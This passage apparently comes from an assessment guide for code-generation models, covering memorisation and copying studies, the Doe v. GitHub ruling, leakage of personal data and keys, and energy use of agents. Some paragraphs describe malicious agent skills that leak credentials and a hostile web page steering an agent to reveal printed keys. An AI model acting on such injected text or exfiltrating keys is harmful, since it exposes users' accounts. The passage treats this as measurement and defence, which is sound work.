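The model's maker could report a copying rate of 0.4% and a critic could report 9.0% from the same 1,000 outputs. The last column changes much less. At the 50% threshold, nearly all the "copies" are code that the other model also wrote, so the critic's figure mostly measures how predictable programming is.

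The measured copying rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a close copy, a tester who makes ten independent attempts and keeps the closest match will report a rate of about 9.6%. A copying rate means little without the threshold, the number of attempts, the prompts and a baseline.

### What tests of models have found

*CodeIPPrompt*, an early benchmark, drew its prompts from licensed code and measured how closely models' completions resembled the originals. Its developers tested open and commercial models and found what they call intellectual property violations in every one. They attributed these to the large share of training data under restrictive licences. Some model makers had included such code on purpose, and some of it got in because people label their repositories inconsistently.

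Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the taxonomy, object in *LiCoEval* that this approach treats any reproduction of licensed code as a violation. Open-source licences permit reuse on certain conditions, so LiCoEval tests whether a model that reproduces someone's code also gives the correct licence. This seems the better test, at least for permissively licensed code, where the licence often requires only a correct notice.

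The team first needed a standard for judging copying when a model's training data is secret. They borrowed the legal idea of "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that independent creation isn't a plausible explanation. To find where that threshold might lie, they used WizardCoder, whose training data is public. They chose 10,000 Python functions it had been trained on and 10,000 it almost certainly hadn't, and had it write the body of each from the surrounding comments, imports, name and description. A level of similarity that appears in the first group but hardly ever in the second is a reasonable sign of copying.

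The design is sensible, but the two groups of functions differ in more than whether they were in WizardCoder's training data. Those in the training data came from permissively licensed projects and the others from projects with restrictive licences, and one group may contain more predictable code. WizardCoder also solved only about half of the HumanEval exercises on its first attempt. A much stronger model might independently write code that WizardCoder would be very unlikely to produce without copying, and the standard would then wrongly classify that code as copied.

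Xu, Gao and colleagues used this standard to test 14 models. Even the best code generators produced code strikingly similar to existing code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models gave no licence information for copyleft code, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to get it right. These models are now old, so an assessor should reuse the method but not the figures.

The most thorough recent study looks for copying that text comparison can't find. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared saved versions of open models (OLMo 3 in two sizes, StarCoder and CrystalCoder) from before and after a late round of training on known code. For most datasets, they picked 5,000 functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained logic an author might want to protect, such as business rules. They gave each model a function's first line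 and whatever came before it, up to 250 tokens in all, and had it write the rest.

They then compared the text and the behaviour of the results. For behaviour, a coding agent wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version on all of them, and calculated:

functional similarity = inputs on which both versions behave identically / all inputs tested

Two versions of a function behaved identically on an input if they returned the same value, raised the same errors, made the same changes to data and wrote the same files. They counted as a match if they scored 0.8 or more, meaning they behaved identically on at least eight inputs out of ten. To count as memorised, a function had to match after the extra training but not before it.

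By text, using a threshold of 0.75 on a measure of shared token sequences, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions. The comparison with the earlier version made a big difference. The larger OLMo 3 closely reproduced 1.6% of functions in one Python dataset, but its earlier version had already managed 1.2%, and only 0.5% met the test for memorisation. (The figures don't subtract exactly because the earlier version also reproduced a few functions that the later one didn't.)

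Comparing how functions behaved showed that the models had memorised another 0.3% to 3.4% of them, even though the text looked different. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model wrote a completely restructured function that gave the same output as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the model's earlier version matched on none. The trained model seems unlikely to have guessed those values.

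For the larger OLMo 3, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or documentation. An assessor who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss many functions that the other would flag.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Meeus and colleagues chose functions with distinctive logic and gave each model the original opening, which makes copying more likely than a fresh request would. The later version of each model had also been trained on other new code, so some of the apparent memorisation may be general improvement. Copying a function's behaviour isn't necessarily copyright infringement, because copyright protects how a program is written and not the method it carries out. A company would still have reason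 to object if a model leaked its pricing rules.

Running the code is slow, at about two minutes for a Python function and five for one in Rust. Checking 5,000 Python functions one after another would take roughly a week. The researchers therefore tried asking a language model to judge whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge caught 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only about 2% of the functions were true matches, so even that low error rate would produce many wrong flags. Among 10,000 functions, the judge would flag about 134 of the 197 matches and about 98 functions that don't match, so around four in ten of its flags would be wrong. It is accurate enough to choose which functions to run, but not to settle a dispute.

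Model makers who want less copying should look at duplicates in the training data. Functions that the larger OLMo 3 reproduced closely in Python had on average 4.8 textual near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had few textual near-copies but 83 functions with a similar meaning, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Most makers already remove textual duplicates, but this probably does little to reduce copying of behaviour.

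### Filters and tools that trace code

A maker can also check the model's output without changing the model itself. GitHub, for example, has offered Copilot users a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Such a filter compares generated code with an index of existing code and withholds any suggestion that matches over a certain length.

A filter that compares output with an index of public code catches the plainest copying, but a small change can defeat it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a memorised passage may differ from the original by as little as a semicolon in place of a comma. Renaming variables can also defeat the filter unless it ignores names, and a filter that compares text would have missed most of the functional copies that Meeus and colleagues found. An index of public code also can't contain the private code that GitHub now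 collects from individual Copilot users, so the filter wouldn't recognise that code if a model repeated it.

Blocking copied code also gives its author no credit. If a filter withholds a function under the MIT licence, the developer loses code they could have used legally by adding a notice. An assessor can test a filter by running the same prompts with it on and off and counting exact, renamed and functional copies separately. For an agent, the test should cover both code written straight into files and suggestions in the editor, since the maker may filter only one of them.

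Tracing tools try to find the source of generated code instead. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents one built as an add-on for Copilot. The tool has a language model search the web for pages related to a piece of generated code, extracts the code from those pages and measures how similar it is to the generated code. It then looks up the licence of any code whose similarity passes a threshold chosen by the user. Because it searches the web, it works even when the training data is secret.

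The researchers tried it on 201 programming tasks. When they set the clone detector to require 80% similarity, every link it kept was relevant. But they couldn't measure how many true sources it missed, because nobody knows the full list of sources for a piece of generated code. The search found a highly relevant page for 26 pieces of code in one set of 101 tasks, and for 11 in the other set of 100. The first set consisted of tasks for which an earlier study had found a relevant page, so 11% is the more realistic figure. Most of the remaining code may be original, or may come from somewhere the search didn't reach.

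The tool found a licence for 240 of the links (about 44%), and 223 of those licences were correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials that state no licence for their code. Bifolco and colleagues assign a single licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, to everything on Stack Overflow, although older posts there carry earlier versions of it. The page that the tool finds may also be a copy or contain code that a model wrote, so developers who credit it could be crediting the wrong person.

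### Doe v. GitHub

The best-known lawsuit over credit for code began in 2022, when anonymous programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI on behalf of everyone in the same position. They alleged that Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it. Their claims included breach of the open-source licences, unjust enrichment and negligence.

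Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. The section forbids people to remove or alter "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, without permission. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that sided with the defendants on this point, noted that the plaintiffs did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

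The trial judge, Jon Tigar, narrowed the case in stages. Early in 2024 Tigar dismissed several state-law claims for good because they asserted essentially the same rights as federal copyright law, as Barry Sookman (2024) explains. Tigar also dismissed the DMCA claims but let the programmers try again, then dismissed those claims again that summer. Tigar held that the law covers only identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI litigation. Two claims for breach of contract survived.

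If only identical copies count, changing a single variable name might be enough to escape the law. The programmers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (Mealey's, 2025) summarises their two arguments. They say that the law does not require a model's output to be an identical copy, and that the companies had in any case used exact copies of the code, with the information removed, to train their models.

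Three judges heard the appeal on 11 February 2026. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* reports that they doubted the programmers had shown any real injury. The programmers' lawyer said that courts had long experience deciding whether someone has copied enough of a work to matter. GitHub's lawyer replied that "stripping is an act" and that the programmers had to explain how it happened. OpenAI's lawyer asked the court to go beyond the question of identical copies and rule that a company removes information only when it tampers with an existing work, not when it fails to add a notice to something new.

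The court ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026, largely on the ground that OpenAI's lawyer had proposed. Judge Miller's (2026) opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* accepts that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had the right to sue. But it holds that Copilot and Codex, as the complaint describes them, create new works that never contained the information, and don't remove anything from an existing copy.

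This largely shifts the question from whether the copies are identical to whether someone removed a notice. The complaint included examples of output that was "essentially verbatim", but the claim still failed. A close match can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026).

The judges didn't decide whether training is fair use, and nobody had asked them whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. They refused to consider the argument about training data because the programmers hadn't properly raised it in time, so someone else can still bring it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported the defendants, therefore overstates the ruling with its headline that the court "saves AI training". The two contract claims, which the appeal didn't cover, are still in the case. They may matter more to an assessor than the DMCA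 claim did, since they concern whether a company broke the terms of the licences.

One day after the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling, Anthropic cited it in a case brought by music publishers to support dismissing the publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

This decision shouldn't change a score for source acknowledgement. When a model reproduces code without naming its authors, they go uncredited whether or not section 1202(b) gives them a remedy. An assessor should record the legal risk in a separate, dated entry, because that risk will change as courts rule on the remaining claims.

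### Clones of commercial software

Most of the checks so far look for copies of training code. A coding agent can also copy a product that its user shows it. A user might ask for a program that does everything an expensive design package does, or have the agent rebuild the source code of a game from the finished program. The training data may contain nothing from the company behind the product, in which case an audit of that data would not reveal the copying.

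How the agent worked matters more here than how similar the result looks. An agent that works only from a description of what the program does may produce an independent work, since American copyright law doesn't protect a method of operation. An agent that starts from the finished program, which is usually sold as machine code, translates it back into source code that people can read. The names and comments will be new, because the originals weren't in the machine code, and a text comparison with the company's private source might show little overlap. But if the rebuilt source compiles to exactly the same machine code, it is a reconstruction of the original.

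Programmers have long used a "clean room" to make compatible software without copying. One group studies the original and writes a specification, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from it. Two sessions with a coding agent can imitate this, but only if the model didn't learn the original in training. It probably didn't if the original is a commercial product with secret source code, but it almost certainly did if the original is a popular open-source library, and then the second session isn't clean. Someone who has an agent rewrite a copyleft library to release it under a permissive licence therefore can't rely on the new text being different. In the city example from Meeus and colleagues, a model reproduced the substance of code it had learned while changing nearly all of the wording.

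An assessor can't decide whether a clone is legal, but can find out most of the facts a court would want. The logs should show which files, manuals and instructions the agent received, and whether it opened the original program. The original program's licence may forbid taking it apart. Images, sounds and text from the original need their own check, because they have separate copyright and a code comparison won't detect them. If the logs are gone, the assessor should record the clone's origin as unknown, even if a similarity test finds no match.

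## Checking for personal data and secrets

Code that is free to copy can still contain passwords and other information that should not be copied. Assessing "privacy and security" in the ES-CodeGen taxonomy requires checking whether a model's inputs and outputs contain private or confidential information.

Programmers put their names and email addresses in licence notices, and Git, which records a project's changes, attaches both to every commit. Some programmers also paste real customers' details into test files. Programs also need secrets such as access keys. An access key is a long, random string that a program sends to a service, such as a cloud provider, to prove who is calling. Anyone else who has the key can usually make the same requests. Programmers should keep keys out of their code, but typing one in is quicker, and a key that is later deleted remains in the change history.

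The security company GitGuardian detected 23.8 million secrets in changes to public GitHub code in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which quotes this figure, warns that it counts what a vendor's detectors flagged, not keys that still worked. The difference can be large. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million new secrets for 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in files that connect AI agents to outside tools, and only 2,117 of that group (about 9%) were valid.

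Personal data and secrets can leak in two ways. A model may memorise them in training and reproduce them for other users, or users may send them to the company that runs the model in their prompts and files. Cleaning the training data reduces memorisation but does not affect what users send. If the company also trains on its users' data, as GitHub does with individual Copilot plans, the model can memorise a secret that a user sends and reproduce it for others.

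### Finding personal data before training

Two numbers describe how well a detector works:

precision = real items flagged / all items flagged

recall = real items flagged / all real items present

Low precision means that the detector damages harmless code, and low recall means that it leaves secrets behind.

BigCode first tested its tools on a small benchmark, which Ben Allal and colleagues built for SantaCoder. They took 4,000 code files in 11 languages and used search patterns and an existing secret detector to pick 400 that probably contained personal data. Twelve volunteers labelled these files, one person per file, and one member then reviewed all the labels. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network) and 34 keys. The tools' precision and recall were above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision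 was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly above 50%.

Thirty-four keys is a small sample. If the tools found 18 of them, the true recall could be from about 37% to 69%. The same kinds of tools had helped choose the files, so a key they couldn't recognise was less likely to be in the benchmark. This probably made the recall look better than it was.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) collected 12,000 files for the next model, StarCoder, each about 50 lines long, in 31 languages. They picked more than 5,000 of these at random to avoid favouring the existing tools. Paid crowd workers labelled 22,950 items, and the team trained a detector on most of the files. The table compares the detector with the older tools on 4,000 files kept back for testing.

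| Kind of data | Items in the test | Older tools: precision | Older tools: recall | Trained detector: precision | Trained detector: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,742 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| IP addresses | 521 | 71.3% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Keys | 118 | 3.6% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Names | 1,298 | not covered | not covered | 86.5% | 97.4% |
| Passwords | 148 | not covered | not covered | 70.9% | 96.0% |
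| Usernames | 346 | not covered | not covered | 52.2% | 74.8% |

The older tools' precision on keys was almost 80% on the first benchmark and below 4% on the second, where only 58 of the roughly 1,600 strings they flagged were real keys. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to languages such as Go and C#, which the first benchmark barely covered. A detector's precision is therefore hard to interpret unless its developer also reports which files it was measured on.

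The labels also had errors. The team checked 300 files and found that the crowd workers had caught 91% of the keys, and that 78% of the strings they had labelled as keys really were keys. Both figures were close to 50% for identity numbers, so the team left these out and the detector doesn't look for them.

Before training StarCoder, the team ran the detector over 815 gigabytes of data. They replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, and IP addresses with invented ones. They left usernames in the code because the detector was too poor at recognising them. To reduce false alarms, they ignored any name without a space in it. Chinese and Japanese names written in their own scripts usually have no space, so this rule would leave most of them in the data and give those people less protection.

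The detector also couldn't reliably identify why a name was there. More than half of the names the crowd workers labelled were in licence notices, where authors put them to claim credit. Masking those names does little to protect privacy and removes the credit the licence was meant to secure.

An assessor should ask which detector covered which part of the data. In GitHub discussions, for example, BigCode used the new detector only to find names and used search patterns to find keys. It also published the masked data separately from the Stack, under the name StarCoderData. A developer who says only that a model was trained on "the Stack" therefore hasn't shown that anyone removed the personal data.

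### How many keys remain

A maker may report how many keys it removed, but the number left behind matters more. An assessor can estimate it from the detector's precision and recall:

keys left = strings flagged × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

Ben Allal and colleagues' tools flagged about 8.5 million email addresses, IP addresses and keys in 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files. Suppose a tenth of these, or 850,000, were flagged as keys. At the first benchmark's 80% precision and 50% recall, the tools would have found 680,000 real keys and missed another 680,000. At the second benchmark's precision and recall, they would have found about 31,000 and missed about 32,000. Recall is nearly the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the flagged strings would not be keys.

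With a recall of 81%, the trained detector would miss about 260,000 keys in the first case and 12,000 in the second. Many of these would be harmless because their owners have cancelled them or the model never memorises them. But a single working key to a hospital's database could do serious damage. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that scrubbing the training data reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them.

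### Testing what a finished model repeats

To measure leakage from a trained model, testers have it write code that calls for personal data or keys, and collect the strings that look real. They then search the training data for those strings. If the training data isn't public, they search GitHub instead, and people judge whether each match is genuine.

*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) did this with Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models and two DeepSeek models from 2025. Both teams kept only strings with between 1 and 100 matches on GitHub, since a string with thousands of matches is probably a stock example. The GPT and DeepSeek rows are averages per model.

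| Models | Outputs requested | Left after automatic filtering | 1–100 matches on GitHub | Confirmed by people | Confirmed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,560 | 1,443 | 124 | 43 | 16.8 |
| GPT | 6,000 | 1,489 | 302 | 106 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek | 6,000 | 1,457 | 195 | 80 | 13.3 |

Niu and colleagues summarise their result as leaks from about 8% of prompts, which is 43 leaks divided by 512 prompts. Dividing by the 2,560 outputs instead gives about 1.7%, so anyone comparing studies has to check what the percentage refers to. Thirty-three of the leaks were identifying details such as email addresses and dates of birth, and only four were secrets such as passwords. In 30 cases the information belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt, often someone named in the same file. A test that checks only for details about the person in the prompt would miss these cases.

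The rates for Codex and the later models are similar, but the prompts and filters were different, so the later models may still have improved. They also declined about a third of the requests. Most of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, whose rates could be higher or lower.

Some of the confirmed leaks are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. A long random key will almost never match one on GitHub by chance, but a common name or a date of birth easily might. Ge and colleagues also included realistic sample data in their prompts, some of it from earlier leaks, so a model may sometimes have repeated its prompt rather than its training data. Their use of human reviewers is a strength, because when they reran Codebreaker, a 2025 method that checks its results automatically, it kept many GitHub matches that weren't clearly leaks.

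### Why a plausible key may not be a real one

A model that has seen thousands of keys can invent another in the right format. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, asked six tools to complete 900 pieces of code involving 18 types of key. Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, and 2,702 contained a plausible key. Only 200 of these keys turned up on GitHub. Of those, 103 had originally been in the file that Copilot was completing, so anyone with the original file already had them. The other 97 came from elsewhere.

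Most of the remaining 2,502 keys are probably invented, but some may come from files that their owners have since deleted or from old versions of projects, neither of which GitHub's search covers. The number of memorised keys is therefore between 200 and 2,702.

Establishing whether a key still works is even harder. Trying a stranger's key means entering their account without permission, which is a crime in many countries even if the tester changes nothing. Niu and colleagues didn't try any of the credentials they found. Huang and colleagues tried only three types, all of which payment companies issue for practice transactions. Two keys worked, and both were examples published in the documentation of Stripe, a payment company. Because the study tested only practice keys, it could not have found a working key that could do harm.

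A tester who finds a dangerous-looking key can report it to the issuing company, which can lawfully check and cancel it. The assessment should include separate counts of plausible keys, keys found in public code and keys known to work. If nobody could check whether the keys work, the last count should be "unknown", not zero.

Huang and colleagues also tried Copilot's filter for suggestions that match public code. The filter must have cut the number of memorised keys substantially, from 200 to around 70, though it is far from guaranteed to block them. It nearly halved the number of plausible keys, and the share of those that were memorised fell from about 7% to 5%. Huang and colleagues describe the effect on memorised keys as small, based on the fall in that share.

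### Secrets in prompts and files

A coding agent can leak secrets that its model never memorised, because it can read them from the user's disk. Whatever the agent reads may become part of the prompt, which goes to the provider unless the model runs on the user's own machine. Many agents need keys to do their work. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside services. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service grant limited access without sharing a password.

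Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined "skills", add-ons that combine written instructions for an agent with code for it to run. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace, searched the sample for risky handling of credentials, and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a sealed environment containing fake keys. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

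Chen and colleagues confirmed leaks in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The careless skills had 1,371 faults, 73.5% of which came from printing sensitive information such as keys, typically while looking for bugs. An ordinary program might show such a message only on the programmer's screen, but an agent's software feeds it back to the model, and a later request or a hostile web page that the agent reads can get the model to reveal it. The 3% figure measures exposure rather than theft, because Chen and colleagues count a printed key as a leak even if no outsider has seen it.

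Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had keys written directly into their files. Commit messages for 72% of these mentioned AI assistance, which the researchers take as a sign that coding assistants spread the habit. This evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to skills without leaks, many of which may also mention AI assistance because the marketplace is for AI add-ons. After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed nearly 92% of the cases with written-in keys. The same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects, so cancelling an exposed key is safer than just deleting it.

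Agents can also publish secrets. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings in the format of access keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As with model output, a string can have the right format without being a real key.

Telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably protect the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models were given a secret in their instructions and told never to reveal it. The secret still affected the output of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 enough for the researchers to recover it more often than by chance. They couldn't do this with Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano when the secret was the same length. A firm should therefore test the model it uses.

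An assessor can run such a test without putting anyone's account at risk by using fake keys that open nothing. They can put several in a copy of a project, each one unique, and give the agent ordinary tasks. They can then search the generated code, commit messages, logs and network traffic for the keys. Because each key is unique, any match must have come from the project and can't have been made up by the model. The assessor should record keys that reached the provider separately from those that reached anyone else. The test can't show how long the provider stores a key or who there can read it, so the firm has to settle those points in its contract with the provider.

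A firm can also keep real keys away from the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a vault, a separate program that holds the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent never reads the keys, so it can't repeat them. It can still misuse the services they give access to, so each key should allow only what the task requires.

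## Calculating energy use and emissions

The ES-CodeGen taxonomy groups energy use and emissions under sustainability. Energy use is easier to measure than consent or credit because it has a unit. Many developers don't publish emissions figures, but an assessor who knows a few facts about a training run can calculate both its energy use and its emissions.

### The formula, worked for two models

Models train on graphics processors (GPUs), and developers usually record how many GPU hours a run took. The rest is multiplication:

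electricity in kWh = GPU hours × average watts per GPU / 1,000

emissions in kg = electricity × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity

The overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.2 means that cooling and other needs add 20% to what the computers use. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide equivalent released per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It depends on how the local grid generates its power.

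Hughes and colleagues give all the inputs for two of BigCode's models:

| | StarCoderBase | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 320,256 | 14,284 |
| Average power per GPU | 280 W | 300 W |
| Electricity for the GPUs | 89,672 kWh | 4,285 kWh |
| Electricity with overhead of 1.2 | 107,606 kWh | 5,142 kWh |
| Carbon intensity per kWh | 0.15495 kg | 0.029 kg |
| Calculated emissions | 16.7 tonnes | 149 kg |
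| Published emissions | 16.68 tonnes | 124 kg |

The StarCoderBase figure matches its published inputs. The SantaCoder figure evidently omits the overhead of 1.2 that the text says it includes, because multiplying 4,285 by 0.029 already gives 124 kg. The 25 kg error does no harm. Finding it took a minute and was possible only because BigCode published its inputs, so readers can't make the same check when a developer publishes only a total.

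StarCoderBase used about 21 times as much electricity as SantaCoder but caused about 112 times the emissions, because SantaCoder was trained in Montreal, where power is very clean. On the same grid, training StarCoderBase would have caused only about 3.1 tonnes of emissions. An assessor should therefore record energy and emissions separately, and check whether the carbon intensity figure is for the local grid or has been lowered to reflect clean power that the company bought elsewhere.

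### What a published total leaves out

BigCode counted only GPU power plus overhead. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates of AI energy use, notes that AI processors account for 58% of the energy that Google counts for a typical prompt. Ordinary processors, memory, idle machines and cooling use the rest. If the same share applied to StarCoderBase, its emissions would be about 24 tonnes. That is probably too high, since a training cluster spends less time idle than a public service does, but BigCode's figure of 16.7 tonnes is almost certainly too low.

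The formula also covers only the hours entered into it. Before a final run, developers train smaller models, compare settings and abandon runs that go wrong. SantaCoder came from the first of BigCode's two development cycles, so its emissions should arguably be added to StarCoder's, which would increase them by less than 1%. Outsiders cannot estimate how much the earlier runs would add for a commercial model.

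Making the hardware also takes energy. An assessor could assign each training run a share of that energy in proportion to the hours it used the hardware, but would need figures from the manufacturer.

These calculations also omit water. In 2023, American data centres directly consumed about 0.38 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, and generating the electricity consumed about 4.5 litres more. At those averages, training StarCoderBase would have consumed roughly 41,000 litres at the data centre and 486,000 litres at power stations. The same consumption does more harm in a desert than beside a large river.

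Even a correct emissions total can mislead if it is unclear what the total covers. Meta gives two totals for Code Llama, 65.3 tonnes for nine models and 228.55 tonnes for twelve. If Meta calculated both in the same way, the three later models account for 163 tonnes, or about 54 each, compared with about 7 each for the first nine, presumably because the later models were much larger. The average per model is about 7 tonnes using the first total and 19 using the second, but neither average describes the 34-billion-parameter model whose card reports the first total. Meta also built Code Llama from Llama 2, an earlier general-purpose model, so a buyer should ask whether either total includes Llama 2's training.

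### Why agents use so much more than single answers

None of these totals includes the electricity used to run the finished model. Estimates for a short chat answer are fairly consistent. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for its median Gemini text prompt in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how the company calculated it. Bahi compared five estimates for ordinary chat services and found them all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Longer requests use much more. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 request with 10,000 tokens of input and a lot of reasoning.

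No provider has published measurements for its coding agents. The best available figures come from two heavy users of Claude Code, who multiplied the token counts in their own logs by estimates of the energy per token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 Wh for a median session and 1,300 Wh for a median day, often with two or three agents running at once. Zeke Hausfather, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), estimated about 150 Wh per typed prompt and 600 Wh for a median session, based on eight weeks of use.

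Bahi lists 321 Wh as the reference value for a session, but this is the midpoint between 41 and 600, not an estimate of typical use. The two users' sessions differed greatly in length. Couch's median session involved 24 calls to the model and about 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's involved over a hundred calls and about ten million tokens.

Most of those tokens are text that the model has already read. Each time an agent takes a step, the model receives its instructions, the conversation so far, and the files and results it has collected. If the first call contains s tokens and each step adds a more, then n calls read this many tokens in total:

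n × s + a × n(n − 1) / 2

Couch's sessions began with almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. If each call then added 500 tokens, a session of 24 calls would process 618,000 tokens in total, close to the real median. Doubling the calls to 48 would raise the total about 2.5 times, to roughly 1.5 million.

Providers reduce the work by caching, or storing, the results of earlier processing. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of the tokens came from the cache and the model wrote only about 0.4%. The total therefore depends most on the energy needed to reread a cached token, which no provider discloses. Both users assumed that rereading a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a fresh one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price, but prices also reflect business strategy. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25%, along with other published methods, and got totals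 from 70 to 330 kWh for the eight weeks, with a best estimate of 170 kWh.

Teams of agents can use even more energy. *WFDB-x* (2026) used one main agent and 166 sub-agents over 15 days to develop a software package in seven programming languages. The agents read 4.73 billion tokens. Even if all of those tokens came from the cache, reading them would take about 184 kWh at Couch's rates, roughly what an average American home uses in six days.

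Energy per request also doesn't show how much energy goes to failed attempts. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, propose dividing the energy of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of tasks done correctly. *AgentStop* (2026) reports on a coding agent that runs on consumer hardware. The agent solved 18.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and used about 3 Wh on each failed attempt. If its successful attempts used as much energy as its failed ones, it used about 16 Wh in total for each task it solved.

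Measured by energy per success, an agent is often a poor choice for a task that a single call can do. Panigrahy and colleagues compared the two approaches 45 times, on reasoning, calculation and tool use rather than coding. The agent used more energy per success in 41 comparisons. It used less in the other four, which all involved a calculation that the model usually got wrong without a calculator.

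In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) found much the same for five software tasks, including writing code and finding security flaws. On average, groups of agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query. The single query was also the most accurate on average in four of the five tasks, and the groups did better only at finding security flaws. But the tasks were fairly self-contained. The comparison doesn't help a firm that needs to open a project, run its tests and repair a fault spread over several files, because a single query can't do that.

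### Training compared with a model's working life

Whether training or use takes more energy depends on how people use the model. Suppose training takes 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), about 76 times the figure for OLMo 2 7B, and 100,000 programmers use the model for two years of 220 working days each. The energy per use comes from Bahi's reference values, and the other numbers are invented.

| Use per programmer per day | Energy per use | Total over two years | Compared with training |
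|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers | 0.34 Wh | 299 MWh | 3% |
| 10 agent tasks | 150 Wh | 66,000 MWh | 6.6 times |

An assessor could ignore use and focus on training when a model gives short answers, but agents use more energy than training does. The estimate for an agent task is uncertain, ranging from 60 to 290 Wh, but even at 60 Wh, use would take 2.6 times as much energy as training. If the developer replaced the model after six months, use at 60 Wh per task would total 6,600 MWh, which is less than training took. Developers that release new models often should therefore report training energy for each one.

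These figures can change quickly. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Total energy use may not fall with energy per token, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. For now, one heavy user's emissions are modest. The Climate Brink estimates that a year of Hausfather's use emits about 370 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly 2% of an average American's emissions.

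### Whether generated programs use more energy

A program uses electricity every time it runs, so an inefficient one may eventually use more than the model did in writing it. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared programs by 20 models with human solutions to 878 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The human solutions were about 1.17 times as efficient as those of the best model, DeepSeek-v3, and more than twice as efficient as those of Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the worst cases, generated programs used 450 times as much energy as the human ones.

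Results from other studies are more mixed. *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?* (2025) tested three models on hard LeetCode problems and found that generated code sometimes used less energy than an efficient human solution. The results were best in Python, where energy use tends to matter least in practice.

Apsan, Stoico and colleagues (2025) ran Python solutions to nine problems on three machines in *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models*. Human solutions were 16% more energy-efficient than generated ones on a server and 3% more on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer, but generated solutions were 25% more energy-efficient on a desktop PC. An assessor should therefore measure energy use on the kind of machine that will run the code.

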